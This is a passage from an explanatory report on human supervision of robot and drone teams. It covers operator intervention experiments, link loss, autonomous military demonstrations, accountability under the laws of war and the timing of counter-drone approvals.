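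A designer should therefore not expect every mission to gain 11 per cent. Operator control made no difference to the number of objects found in half of the pairs, but doubled it in one. The operator served as a backup for when a robot could not recover by itself. Software that generated a new task beyond the gap might also have prevented this failure, but only if its designers had foreseen the problem.

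The evidence is also weaker than the totals suggest. Robinson and colleagues ran significance tests on the operators' workload but not on finds, ground covered or safety. Control did better in three pairs and the same in three, but if it made no difference, the three unequal pairs would still all favour the same side one time in four. There were two safety events with control and three without it, too few to compare.

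Only two operators took part, each with experience of about 100 missions, so the results don't apply to beginners. Each operator did the mission with control first, so he had already seen the course when he checked the robots' finds in the second mission. This may have made control look less useful than it was. Another rule favored control, because operators could correct an object's identity or position only when they had it. One of them credited himself with a find that the robots had not placed correctly. Some of the extra finds may therefore have come from better interpretation of the images, with no change in where the robots went.

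### Recognising what the vehicles have found

An earlier simulation separates searching an area from spotting what is in it. In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, Wang and Lewis asked 14 people to use three simulated robots to look for victims in a damaged building. In manual mode, participants planned every route, and the robots did not cooperate. In mixed mode, the robots explored by themselves and avoided duplicating one another's work, while participants could redirect them, steer them or turn their cameras. The researchers also ran 32 trials with no operator.

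Robots without an operator explored significantly more of the building than manually controlled ones. According to the paper's introduction, mixed teams searched wider areas than autonomous ones, but there was no significant difference in its own test. Operators did find significantly more victims than the autonomous robots, in both manual and mixed modes. The autonomous robots found a median of 5 of the 14 victims, while operators found a median of 7 in one building and 8 in the other. Mixed mode had only a marginal advantage over manual mode in victims found.

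The size of that gap depends on how the researchers defined a find. Their software could not recognise victims, so in the autonomous trials they counted a victim as found if it stayed on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the robot's small video picture. A person might recognise a victim from a briefer or more distant view, and could turn the camera towards something suspicious. A looser rule would have raised the robots' score. The comparison shows that having a person watch the video helped in this system, but it is weak evidence of how many victims robots with recognition software would miss.

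Robinson and colleagues' robots had software for recognizing objects, but avoiding missed objects meant accepting many false alarms. An operator therefore checked every find, even in the missions where he could not direct the robots. Those missions tested autonomous exploration, but not fully autonomous recognition.

Directing the robots also slowed this checking. Operators with control took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. The researchers had not asked them to hurry, but the delay matters if the object is a person.

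The mission records show this for the mannequin:

| Average time from the start of the mission | With operator control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot detected the mannequin | 3 min 12 s | 4 min 6 s |
| The operator looked at the detection | 6 min 13 s | 5 min 56 s |

When the operator could control the robots, they reached the mannequin almost a minute sooner on average, but the operator looked at its picture slightly later. In one mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, and the operator didn't look at the picture until almost 11 minutes in. Each average comes from only six missions, and that one delay heavily influences the results. Even so, they suggest that a faster search may not lead to a faster rescue if the same person has to guide the vehicles and check their pictures. Robinson and colleagues suggest giving such an operator fewer robots, or relieving him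 of control tasks so that he can respond quickly.

Wang and Lewis also report that participants who switched more often between robots found more victims. In mixed mode, how often they switched accounted for about half of the variation between people. The researchers attribute this to the moving cameras, which show each part of the building only briefly, so an operator who stays with one robot misses what the others pass. It is also possible that more skilful participants both switched more and spotted more victims.

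### Changing what the planner aims for

An operator can change the formula that scores plans instead of changing individual plans. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this with 30 people using OPS-USERS. One group had a fixed formula. A second group could choose one priority at a time from five: covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had added, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A third group could choose any combination of the five.

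Priorities the operator selected had a weight of 1, and the others had a weight of 0.05. But destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it, so that the planner could not schedule an attack without permission. Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, and in one the orders changed every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall area covered, targets found, tracking or hostile targets destroyed. The group that could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the others. It also rated its own performance and confidence higher, although its measured results were not significantly better. An operator's confidence in an interface is therefore poor evidence that the interface improves the mission.

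Choosing a single priority helped when the orders had a single aim. Operators limited to one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put finding targets first. But they changed the formula an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine priorities. An operator who wants to track targets and save fuel has to keep switching if he can select only one, and he may make a mistake each time.

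Three members of the single-priority group destroyed a hostile target when the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think the amount of interaction probably led to these errors. The link is uncertain, because three such errors spread at random over three groups of ten would all fall in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The operator had to approve every launch, so human approval did not prevent these errors.

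Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance with several interfaces, some of which let them adjust the weights. An interface with fixed weights produced the best plans, judged by mission time and the value of the targets, but participants preferred to have control. They said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, including their own tolerance for risk. Their plans may have been worse, or the score may have left out things that mattered to them. A comparison based on the planner's own formula cannot show which, because the planner is built to maximise that formula.

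### When intervening does harm

Robinson's operators described interventions that had been unnecessary or harmful. One recalled a cave mission outside the experiment in which operators lost confidence in the robots and took over, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. Another felt more inclined to intervene on a day when he was in a bad mood, though he thought the harder course might have been the reason. In the final pair of missions, the robots alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. After watching such missions, one operator said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in.

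Skill at judging when to step in varies with experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch recordings of one simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when left alone.

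| Group | When they intervened | Area covered, compared with the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 novices | Earliest | No significant difference |
| 11 people with some knowledge of robotics or AI | Later | Significantly more |
| 5 experienced users | Later | Significantly more |

Novices tended to step in as soon as the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle, and some of their interventions reduced the area it covered. Experienced users gave the robot longer to free itself, and their waypoints more often directed it away from the trouble. Novices were still about as confident as experienced users, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the middle group averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no rating, so these averages come from few people.

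In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than after human intervention. It kept making progress until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed this mistake, and most intervened at other moments, when the robot didn't need help. The overall results may overstate the benefit of intervention, because the researchers had built a failure into every tunnel. In ordinary missions, where failures are rarer, a larger share of interventions could be unnecessary. The experiment also used only one robot, so it did not measure what happens to other vehicles while the operator attends to one.

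When an operator supervises several vehicles, waiting before he steps in also saves him time. Suppose a stuck drone frees itself within 20 seconds in seven cases out of ten, and freeing it by hand takes him 30 seconds. If he always steps in at once, ten incidents take him 300 seconds. If he waits 20 seconds first, only three drones still need his help, which takes 90 seconds, though each of those three stays stuck for an extra 20 seconds. Waiting is sensible over an open beach, but not if the drone is drifting towards a cliff.

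Too much direction can also hurt results even when each command is reasonable. In Wang and Lewis's manual mode, participants who gave very few or very many waypoints found fewer victims than those in between. In mixed mode, the number of waypoints mattered less. Participants who trusted the robots, and changed the robots' plans only when they had time to spare, found more victims, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

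Wang and Lewis also cite a simulated firefighting study by Schurr and colleagues in which human intervention made the team perform worse. They suggest that the plans depended on one another in ways the operator could not follow. Moving one fire engine might seem sensible but leave another without water. An operator can more safely redirect a drone that is searching its own cove.

The poorer results under frequent replanning are harder to blame on the operator. The guided teams in OPS-USERS covered less area and found fewer targets when new plans arrived every 30 seconds than when they arrived every 120. The operator also faced about 20 decisions, rather than five, in ten minutes. But the obedient operator's vehicles also searched less area at short intervals, even though he spent no time deliberating. At least part of the loss therefore came from the vehicles having less time to search.

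### When one setting reaches every vehicle

A command to the whole team saves the operator effort, but any error in it reaches every vehicle. An accident at a drone light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 shows how this can happen, although the errors were made before take-off. The crew had prepared 500 drones and rebooted the whole fleet shortly before the show, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. They removed two faulty drones, and every other system showed green.

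Nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The whole show was also misaligned by 7 degrees, so a drone 100 metres from the centre of rotation would be about 12 metres out of place. The misalignment brought the electronic boundary too close to the audience, and the crew had set that boundary at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1. Drones collided soon after take-off and fell. One hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. The crew and police recovered about 43 of the affected drones, and another five probably fell into the lake.

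This accident is only partly an example of an operator causing harm. The mistakes were in instructions loaded before launch, so they could also occur with a team designed to fly without remote input. Remote input was also little help once the drones were in the air. The pilot judged that pausing the show would be more dangerous than letting it continue, because of the steps involved and the drones' flight paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely.

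The NTSB had not yet stated a probable cause. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, later suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show. The company proposed more preparation time, more training and a second person to check that the crew had completed every step. Software could do part of that check by blocking the launch until every drone had confirmed that it held the right file. A missing file is easy to detect automatically, but software could detect the misalignment only if it had an independent record of where the show should be.

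### Effects by decision

The table grades the evidence for each decision separately, since the experiments support human input for some decisions much better than for others.

| Decision | Effect of human input | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search, and when to return | More targets or objects found, and sometimes more ground covered | Moderate: a simulation with nine selected operators and a small field test both favour it |
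| How to free a stuck vehicle | A large gain in one field mission, but harm when operators step in needlessly or clumsily | Weak to moderate: few field failures, and a simulation with failures built in |
| Whether a find is real | Filters out false alarms, but checking slows down when the operator also directs vehicles | Moderate for the systems tested, but better recognition software could change it |
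| How to track a known target | No measurable gain | Weak to moderate: one short simulation with few targets |
| How to keep an armed drone in position | No measurable gain | Weak to moderate: the same simulation, with clear rules for the task |
| What the planner should aim for | No overall gain in results, but better awareness when operators can combine priorities | Moderate: 30 people in one simulation |
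| Which settings to load into the whole team | Not compared, but one error can affect every vehicle | Weak: one accident, with a preliminary report |

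## The remote link, and the case for working without it

In these experiments, researchers decided when the operator could intervene. On a real mission, a headland, a crowded radio channel or a jammer can cut the operator's link at any moment. A designer who wants to keep remote input has to know what kind of link each decision needs and what the vehicles should do without one.

### What the link has to carry

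Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, limits some decisions far more than others. Live video from one drone might take 4 million bits a second, while an order to search the northern beach might take 1,600 bits. Over a weak link carrying 1,000 bits a second, the order would arrive in 1.6 seconds. A still picture of 400,000 bits would take almost seven minutes, and one second of video would take more than an hour. The operator could still redirect a drone after the family's phone call, but he couldn't judge whether a pale shape in the surf was a person. Software aboard the drone that picks out the few pictures worth sending saves far more bandwidth than shorter commands would.

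Coverage depends on distance and obstacles. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast writes that high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, though newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more. Relays on the ground or on other drones can extend the range. In the coast search, one drone could hover above the headland and relay messages for another behind it, but the relay drone would then do no searching.

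Much shorter delays ruin teleoperation than affect an order to change task. Suppose an operator is steering a drone by hand towards a gap in the rocks, and it is 4 metres too far right. Every second, he orders a sideways move equal to the offset on his screen. If the picture is up to date, his first order puts the drone on course. If it is one second old, he orders a second 4-metre move before he sees that the first one worked, and the drone swings between 4 metres right and 4 metres left for as long as he steers this way. If it is two seconds old, the swings grow. With the one-second delay, he can steady the drone by correcting only half the offset each time, but it then takes five seconds to settle within half a metre, and in a gust he may not have that long.

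A change of task involves no such repeated correction. If the northern beach is 6 kilometres away and the drone flies at 10 metres a second, the trip takes 600 seconds. At worst, the drone is flying directly away from the beach while the order is in transit. Each second of delay then makes it arrive two seconds later, because it spends one second flying the wrong way and another coming back.

| Delay | Distance flown before a steering correction takes effect | Latest extra arrival time at the beach |
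|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 m | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 m | 1 second |
| 2 seconds | 20 m | 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 20 seconds |

A 10-second delay lengthens the trip by at most about 3 per cent, but it could make a hand-flown drone hit the cliff. Walker and colleagues' simulated swarm fits this pattern, since a 10-second delay in each direction reduced participants' target count by only about a sixth.

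An attacker can jam a link, drowning its messages in noise, or intrude on it by sending false ones. A coded signature on each command lets a vehicle reject a forged order, but does not help a genuine order get through jamming. Satellite positioning is a separate weakness, because a vehicle may receive all its orders and still not know where it is. One response to jamming has been to build a better link, which protects remote input but does not remove the need for it. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to their pilot.

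### When the link fails

A vehicle can detect a lost link only by noticing that signals have stopped arriving. The operator's station might send a short signal every second, and the vehicle would treat the link as lost after missing several in a row. If one signal in ten goes missing at random, a vehicle that reacts to three consecutive misses will raise a false alarm about every 18 minutes. Waiting for five takes only two seconds longer and reduces false alarms to about one every 31 hours. In practice, losses come in bursts, for example when a vehicle passes behind a mast, so a designer would allow more time.

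The drone can then respond in one of three usual ways.

| Response | In the coast search | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Fly back to the launch point | The outage is long and little work remains | The way home is unsafe, or all the drones come back at once |
| Wait | Hover, or climb to recover the signal | The outage is short | The battery runs down |
| Continue | Finish searching the cove | The task needs no new information | Somebody has changed the task |

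Designers can combine these responses. A drone might hover for a minute, climb, finish searching its cove and then fly home when its battery reaches a set level. The best response also depends on the task: a drone marking a casualty's position should stay as long as it can, while one surveying an empty beach could go home. According to DARPA (2019), drones that lost contact had until then reverted to their last programmed mission. This is the simplest form of the "continue" response, and it makes no allowance for anything that has happened since launch.

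A team can also split into groups that cannot reach each other. Say drone A flies behind the headland while drone B stays in contact with the operator. B may repeat A's work if it takes over A's cove, but if it doesn't and A has crashed, nobody searches the cove. The team can settle this beforehand. If the search is expected to keep A out of range for eight minutes, B can ignore A's silence for that long and take over the cove if A has not reappeared by the tenth minute.

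The team also needs rules for when the groups meet again. Vehicles can compare the times of their messages and keep the newest, as CBBA does with bids, but they can't just delete cancelled tasks. If the operator cancels cove 3 while A is out of range and B deletes it, A will come back with cove 3 still on its list and pass it to the team as a job to do. B has to keep a timestamped record of the cancellation to prevent this.

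Other decisions cause trouble if two groups make them separately. If each group moved the team's meeting point, they might never find each other. A standard safeguard in computer networks is to let a group make such a change only if it has more than half of the members. The coast search has three drones and a boat, so a group of three could move the meeting point, but neither pair could after an even split.

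### The practical arguments for removing remote input

Unreliable links are the most obvious reason to do without the operator. If a mission needs ten approvals and the link works 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten go through without delay is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With two approvals it is 90 per cent. This is a reason to build vehicles that can carry on when they lose contact, but not to remove the operator, since such vehicles can still accept orders whenever the link works. A cooperating team would also still need radio without an operator, because the vehicles exchange bids and positions over their own links. Steckler notes that swarming technologies have their own vulnerabilities to jamming.

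A working link remains useful because the purpose of a mission can change after launch. The kayaker might walk into a café while the drones are still looking for him. If news that important arrives once every ten hours on average, there is a 5 per cent chance of it arriving during a half-hour search, but it is almost certain to arrive during a week-long ocean survey. Nobody can call back a team that has no link, so it carries on until its instructions end. In the coast search this wastes battery power, but it matters far more if the vehicles can do something irreversible.

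Reaction speed is a better reason to remove the operator, but only for some decisions. Two drones that approach each other at a combined 20 metres a second from 60 metres apart will collide in three seconds. An operator who takes 20 seconds to judge a picture cannot help them, even over a perfect link, so the drones must avoid the collision themselves. Deciding whether to search the northern beach first can wait 20 seconds, because the flight there takes ten minutes.

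Speed also helps only if the software is right, and software can fail in conditions its designers did not foresee. Steckler recounts how an AI surveillance camera missed US Marines who posed as trees or hid inside cardboard boxes. A strategist at a company that builds unmanned ships told him that the ships still struggle to detect whales and dolphins as well as people can, for lack of training data. A learned model's estimates of its own uncertainty also become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, so a drone may fail to alert its operator when it most needs help. An operator who can check on the drone unprompted offers some protection, but only against mistakes slow enough for him to catch.

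The shortage of trained operators is a stronger argument for giving each operator more vehicles than for removing the operator. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 RUSI guest commentary, Richard Drake writes that most cheap, replaceable military vehicles have one operator each. Training an operator for traditional remotely piloted weapons takes three to four weeks. Tollast says that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, and that Ukraine trained 5,000 in the previous year.

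Sixty drones need 60 operators if each operator controls one, but only ten if each supervises six. That change cuts 50 operators. Removing the remaining ten would cut far fewer people and end all human direction during the mission. Drake therefore wants one person to set objectives and supervise many vehicles. Letting software take over the planning would also leave much of the staffing in place. Tollast notes that drivers, engineers and communications specialists support each operator in Ukraine, and their jobs would remain.

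Removing the operator saves wages and radio capacity, but the vehicle then needs to carry better sensors and computers, so the effect on cost varies with the vehicle. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run aboard a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The best navigation methods combine several kinds of sensor, which small expendable drones cannot carry. But some functions are cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone.

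Buying many identical vehicles keeps the price down, but it gives them all the same faults. If three drones each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all three fail together in one mission out of 8,000. If they also have a 1 per cent chance of a software fault that stops all of them, they fail together in at least one mission out of 100. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a fault shared by every copy, and engineers guard against this by using systems of different design.

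An operator adds that kind of variety because he does not run the drones' software, so he may notice when they all make the same wrong turn. He also needs a safe way to stop them, which the pilot at the Orlando light show did not think he had. But an operator can also introduce a shared fault himself, because he can send one order to the whole team.

### Trials without contact or satellite positioning

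DARPA's CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme tested teams of drones without a link to an operator. C4ISRNET's *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019) explains that drones had come to depend heavily on satellites, above all for positioning, so the trials removed satellite positioning too.

In the first of two test series in Arizona, a human commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, and supervised them at first. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft kept to these objectives after communications worsened or failed. They divided the work among themselves and reacted to simulated targets and threats they had not been told about. Communications and GPS were unavailable for extended periods.

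The final trial took place in February 2019, with six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones. Staff introduced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures over four runs. DARPA reports that the team achieved its objectives with communications offline and no GPS. The programme's manager said cooperation in such conditions was the hardest part of the work.

CODE is good evidence that a team can allocate tasks, replan and respond to some surprises without an operator. The commander had already given the vehicles their purpose, however. J.C. Ledé, a technical adviser on autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that CODE's concept was "play-based tactics", so people had also worked out group manoeuvres beforehand. The aircraft still exchanged some information with one another, so the trials do not show how a team performs when every vehicle is cut off from the others.

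The trials provide much less evidence about reliability. DARPA's announcements give no success rate and no comparison with a team in contact with its commander. Even if all four final runs succeeded completely, a team that fails half its missions would have a one in 16 chance of doing the same. The aircraft also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind, although the testers scaled the simulated threats to match. A faster vehicle travels farther while its software replans, so the results may not apply to it.

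### Demonstrations in 2026

More recent flights have mixed different types of vehicle, but most of the accounts come from the manufacturer. Shield AI, a US defence company, makes Hivemind, software that runs on board a vehicle and pilots it. According to MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), the company's V-BAT drone flew in Oklahoma with the Hornet, a drone from its partner Destinus. The drones used a mesh network, in which vehicles pass on one another's messages, and the V-BAT served as a relay. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that Hivemind made decisions on board, using sensor data, the mission's settings and what the other aircraft were doing.

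The company's PR Newswire release describes this flight as the second phase of its work with Destinus, after a first in which Hivemind learned to fly the Hornet alone in under two months. Shield AI (2026) then announced a full-mission exercise in Segovia, Spain, in June.

Similar demonstrations followed with other vehicles. Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026), a company press release, reports one with an unmanned boat in September. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Hivemind had flown the US Air Force's planned drone companions for crewed fighters in formation for the first time. By the companies' accounts, one piece of software can now coordinate several kinds of vehicle. These announcements do not show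 how often the software fails, or how much an operator would have added. The Oklahoma flight reduced the team's need for the remote link, but it also used a relay to extend the link's reach.

Ukraine's multi-drone logistics system has gone beyond demonstrations, and it keeps more human input. According to *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026), an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates collision-avoiding routes for the whole group. The drones take off in turn and fly to their destination without GPS. They all appear on one screen, where the operator can switch between them with a click. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

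These final minutes limit the number of drones he can handle. If each flight took 20 minutes and he steered for the last three, he could serve six drones, as long as they arrived at least three minutes apart. If all six arrived together, the last would wait 15 minutes. Launching the drones one at a time helps spread out their arrivals.

According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also received more drones, so the system may not explain the whole increase. The ministry also goes too far in calling the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS. By its own account, they rely on secure communications, and the operator needs a good enough link to steer by hand at the end.

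The Pentagon is likewise working to improve remote input rather than eliminate it. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced a prize of up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) wants software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. The commander would state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs a partner organisation, said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

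In November the department announced progress on the software, which is meant to let one operator direct vehicles of different kinds. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results when the challenge ends. Until then, we can tell from the programme what the Pentagon wants to buy, but not how well it works.

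### How far routine use lags behind

A person still closely controls most unmanned vehicles in service. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, found in August 2026 that every unmanned system still required at least one human pilot and that many needed a crew. He calls swarming immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, who might be expected to praise the technology, called its state "overstated".

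Automating one part of a flight can still make a large difference. According to a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Precision remained low. In some of these drones, a person selects the destination and software finishes the flight if the link fails. In the Ukrainian logistics system, software flies most of the way and a person finishes. Both arrangements can make sense, because holding a course towards a fixed point takes less judgement than delivering cargo safely to a place that may have changed.

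Tollast writes that armed forces have demonstrated swarms in trials but have not used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. He considers "single operator, multi-platform" a better name for what exists, but warns that the lack of use doesn't prove the idea has no value. According to a 2007 study he cites, one controller would reliably manage no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. He says 100 is possible today.

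Forecasts of when this will change are uncertain. *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow's autonomy* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2026) bases its estimate on drone racing. The research breakthrough in manual racing flight came around 2012, enthusiasts adopted it within three to four years, and armies used it widely from 2022. Comparable research on autonomous racing appeared in 2023, so the article's estimate for robust autonomy on a simple battlefield is 2026 to 2028 at the earliest. One of the 2023 researchers thinks it is more likely to take decades.

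A single earlier technology is weak evidence for a date. Racing also tests how well one drone flies, which is only one of the decisions in question. Vehicles can already divide up a task list by auction. A faster racing drone would be no better at deciding whether to abandon one casualty for another.

### Designs that keep some remote input

A designer can let vehicles work out of contact without giving them complete freedom, for example by loading limits before launch, such as a search boundary, a minimum height or a time to return. In Grosvenor and colleagues' system, no gain in performance can outweigh a breach of such limits. Their design draws on the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the vehicle, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the vehicle nears the edge of its safe range.

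The switch has to happen before the vehicle reaches the limit. If a drone descending at 5 metres a second can slow by 2.5 metres a second every second, it needs 5 metres to stop. If the software checks its height five times a second, the drone may fall another metre between checks. To stay above 20 metres, the verified controller has to take over at 26 metres.

Limits are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. If a false satellite signal throws off a drone's position estimate by 200 metres, the search boundary it follows will be off by the same distance. Limits on flying time and battery charge keep working because the drone can measure both without an outside signal. A time limit also partly makes up for being unable to recall a team, since it caps how long the vehicles can continue a mission that no longer applies.

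Another option is to ask for remote input only at chosen moments. Each drone could climb above the cliffs every ten minutes to send its best pictures and collect new orders. A cancellation would reach it after five minutes on average, and after ten at most. The designer can add contact points before actions the team cannot undo, and let everything else proceed. This works for changing tasks and checking finds, but not for steering by hand, which needs the link throughout.

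The vehicles' authority can also shrink as the link worsens. In the coast search, the rules might look like this:

| Link to the operator | What the drones may do alone | What they may not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Carries video | Share out the coves and inspect sightings | Drop the life raft or change the mission's purpose |
| Carries only short messages | The same, within the areas on the task list | The same, though he can no longer see what he would be approving |
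| Absent for up to ten minutes | Finish the coves they have started | Start new areas or drop the raft |
| Absent for longer | Fly home, avoiding obstacles and one another | Anything else |

A link that comes and goes could make the drones switch repeatedly between these rules. To prevent this, they might give up authority after ten seconds of poor signal but take it back only after a minute of good signal.

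The drawback is that losing the link also stops the work. A jammer could send the whole team home, and a storm could end the search when the kayaker most needs it. CODE's designers instead let their aircraft keep working without the link, and the aircraft went on to engage simulated targets without live human direction. There are moral and legal objections to doing this with real weapons. In a rescue, the designer can let the drones keep searching and block only the actions that would do serious harm if the drones were wrong.

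Even a rule against dropping the raft without approval has a drawback. While the drone can stay, waiting gives the operator a chance to answer. But if a low battery forces the drone to leave first, it carries the raft home and the person in the water gets no help from it. The operator could decide before launch that a drone that has to leave without an answer should first drop the raft if both its ordinary camera and its heat-sensing camera show a person.

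## Responsibility for what the vehicles do, and the rules that require a human

If a drone follows a rule loaded before launch and drops a life raft that hits a swimmer, investigators can examine the operator who loaded the rule and the company that wrote the recognition software. When several vehicles divide tasks among themselves, investigators have more difficulty tracing the harm to a person's decision.

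### How a team spreads responsibility

Suppose fog makes drone A turn back. Drone B moves over to cover part of the water A was covering, drone C moves to fill the gap B left, and together they block the only clear approach for a rescue helicopter. Nobody ordered this, and every drone followed its rules. Testing one drone at a time would have revealed no fault. If anyone made a mistake, it was in combining the rules without testing them on a whole team in fog.

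An operator may also approve many actions at once. If a plan contains 12 actions and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. An operator who would accept the risk of each action might not accept the combined risk, but has to give one answer for the whole plan.

A task can move to another vehicle after the operator has answered. Suppose he approves a raft drop by drone A because its heat-sensing camera shows a person. A's battery runs low, and the auction passes the drop to drone B, which has only an ordinary camera and arrives three minutes later. It is unclear whether his approval covers B's drop. In CBBA, the auction method described earlier, vehicles do not send one another the reasons for an approval. A designer could attach conditions to the task, such as a heat image less than a minute old and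 a position within 20 metres of the one on the operator's screen. B would then have to meet the conditions or request approval again.

### The argument for a human decision

The case for keeping human judgement is strongest when vehicles can do serious harm, above all when they carry weapons. The arguments for it are based on law, dignity and accountability.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might count the people near a bridge, but no agreed formula exists for weighing civilian lives against the military advantage of destroying it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so people have to make this judgement, though they may do so before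 launch. The protocol also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

That duty to cancel is the best legal argument for remote input, because a commander without a link can't call anything back. The argument isn't conclusive, because the duty applies once the mistake becomes apparent, and the protocol does not require every weapon to have a link. Artillery shells, for example, can't be recalled. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for an hour, which leaves far more time for the facts to change.

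The argument from dignity concerns the person who dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, somebody should at least consider a person's life before ending it, and a machine that matches a sensor reading to a category does not do so. One objection is that a soldier who fires a shell at a distant building does not consider each person inside. The argument therefore works best against weapons that pick out individual people, and it barely applies to shooting down a drone with nobody aboard.

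The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the argument from accountability in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argued that if a weapon makes choices nobody could predict or control, blaming its programmers or commander would be unfair, and punishing the machine would make no sense. A team of vehicles makes this problem worse because its behaviour can surprise even people who understand each vehicle.

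### Responsibility before launch

One reply is that responsibility can lie with the people who design, authorise and launch the vehicles. A commander who chooses to release a weapon near civilians without being able to predict its behaviour may be reckless, whatever the software does next. Outside war, the regulator suspended a remote pilot's licence after the Orlando drone show, although the crew had made its mistakes before take-off.

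This reply deals with carelessness better than with bad luck. If the engineers tested the team thoroughly and the commander chose a sensible area, but the vehicles still killed someone through an unforeseen interaction, there may be nobody to blame. A court or government could still make the manufacturer or the state pay compensation, since liability for damage does not always require fault, but criminal punishment usually does. Requiring human approval would not necessarily solve this, because an operator who relied on misleading information might not be to blame either.

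Holding people responsible also depends on records. For the blocked helicopter, investigators would need to find out what data each drone had when it moved, which messages it had received, and who had chosen the rules. A video of the last few seconds would show only that two drones were in the way. This kind of accountability requires logging aboard every vehicle but no remote input.

### Defence against incoming drones

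The other reply is that requiring approval for every action can lead to deaths. Defence against incoming drones is the clearest case, because an attacker can send many at once and the defender has only seconds to respond.

Suppose a base detects ten attack drones 2,000 metres away, flying at 40 metres a second, and has to stop them before they come within 200 metres. The base has 1,800/40 = 45 seconds. Its gun takes 4 seconds to aim and fire at each drone and never misses. The operator takes 5 seconds to judge whether a target is hostile.

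| What the operator does | Drones stopped |
|---|---|
| Approves each target, and starts on the next only after the gun has fired | 5 |
| Approves each target while the gun deals with the previous one | 8 |
| Takes 5 seconds to approve all ten as a group | 10, with no time to spare |
| Authorises the gun beforehand, and can stop it | 10, with 5 seconds to spare |

In the last case the operator can veto a shot, but the veto may have little effect. If he checks the targets in the order in which the gun fires, he finishes each check after the gun has fired at that target. If he starts with the last target in the queue, he can check four before the gun reaches them. The order in which the display shows the targets therefore affects how much control he has.

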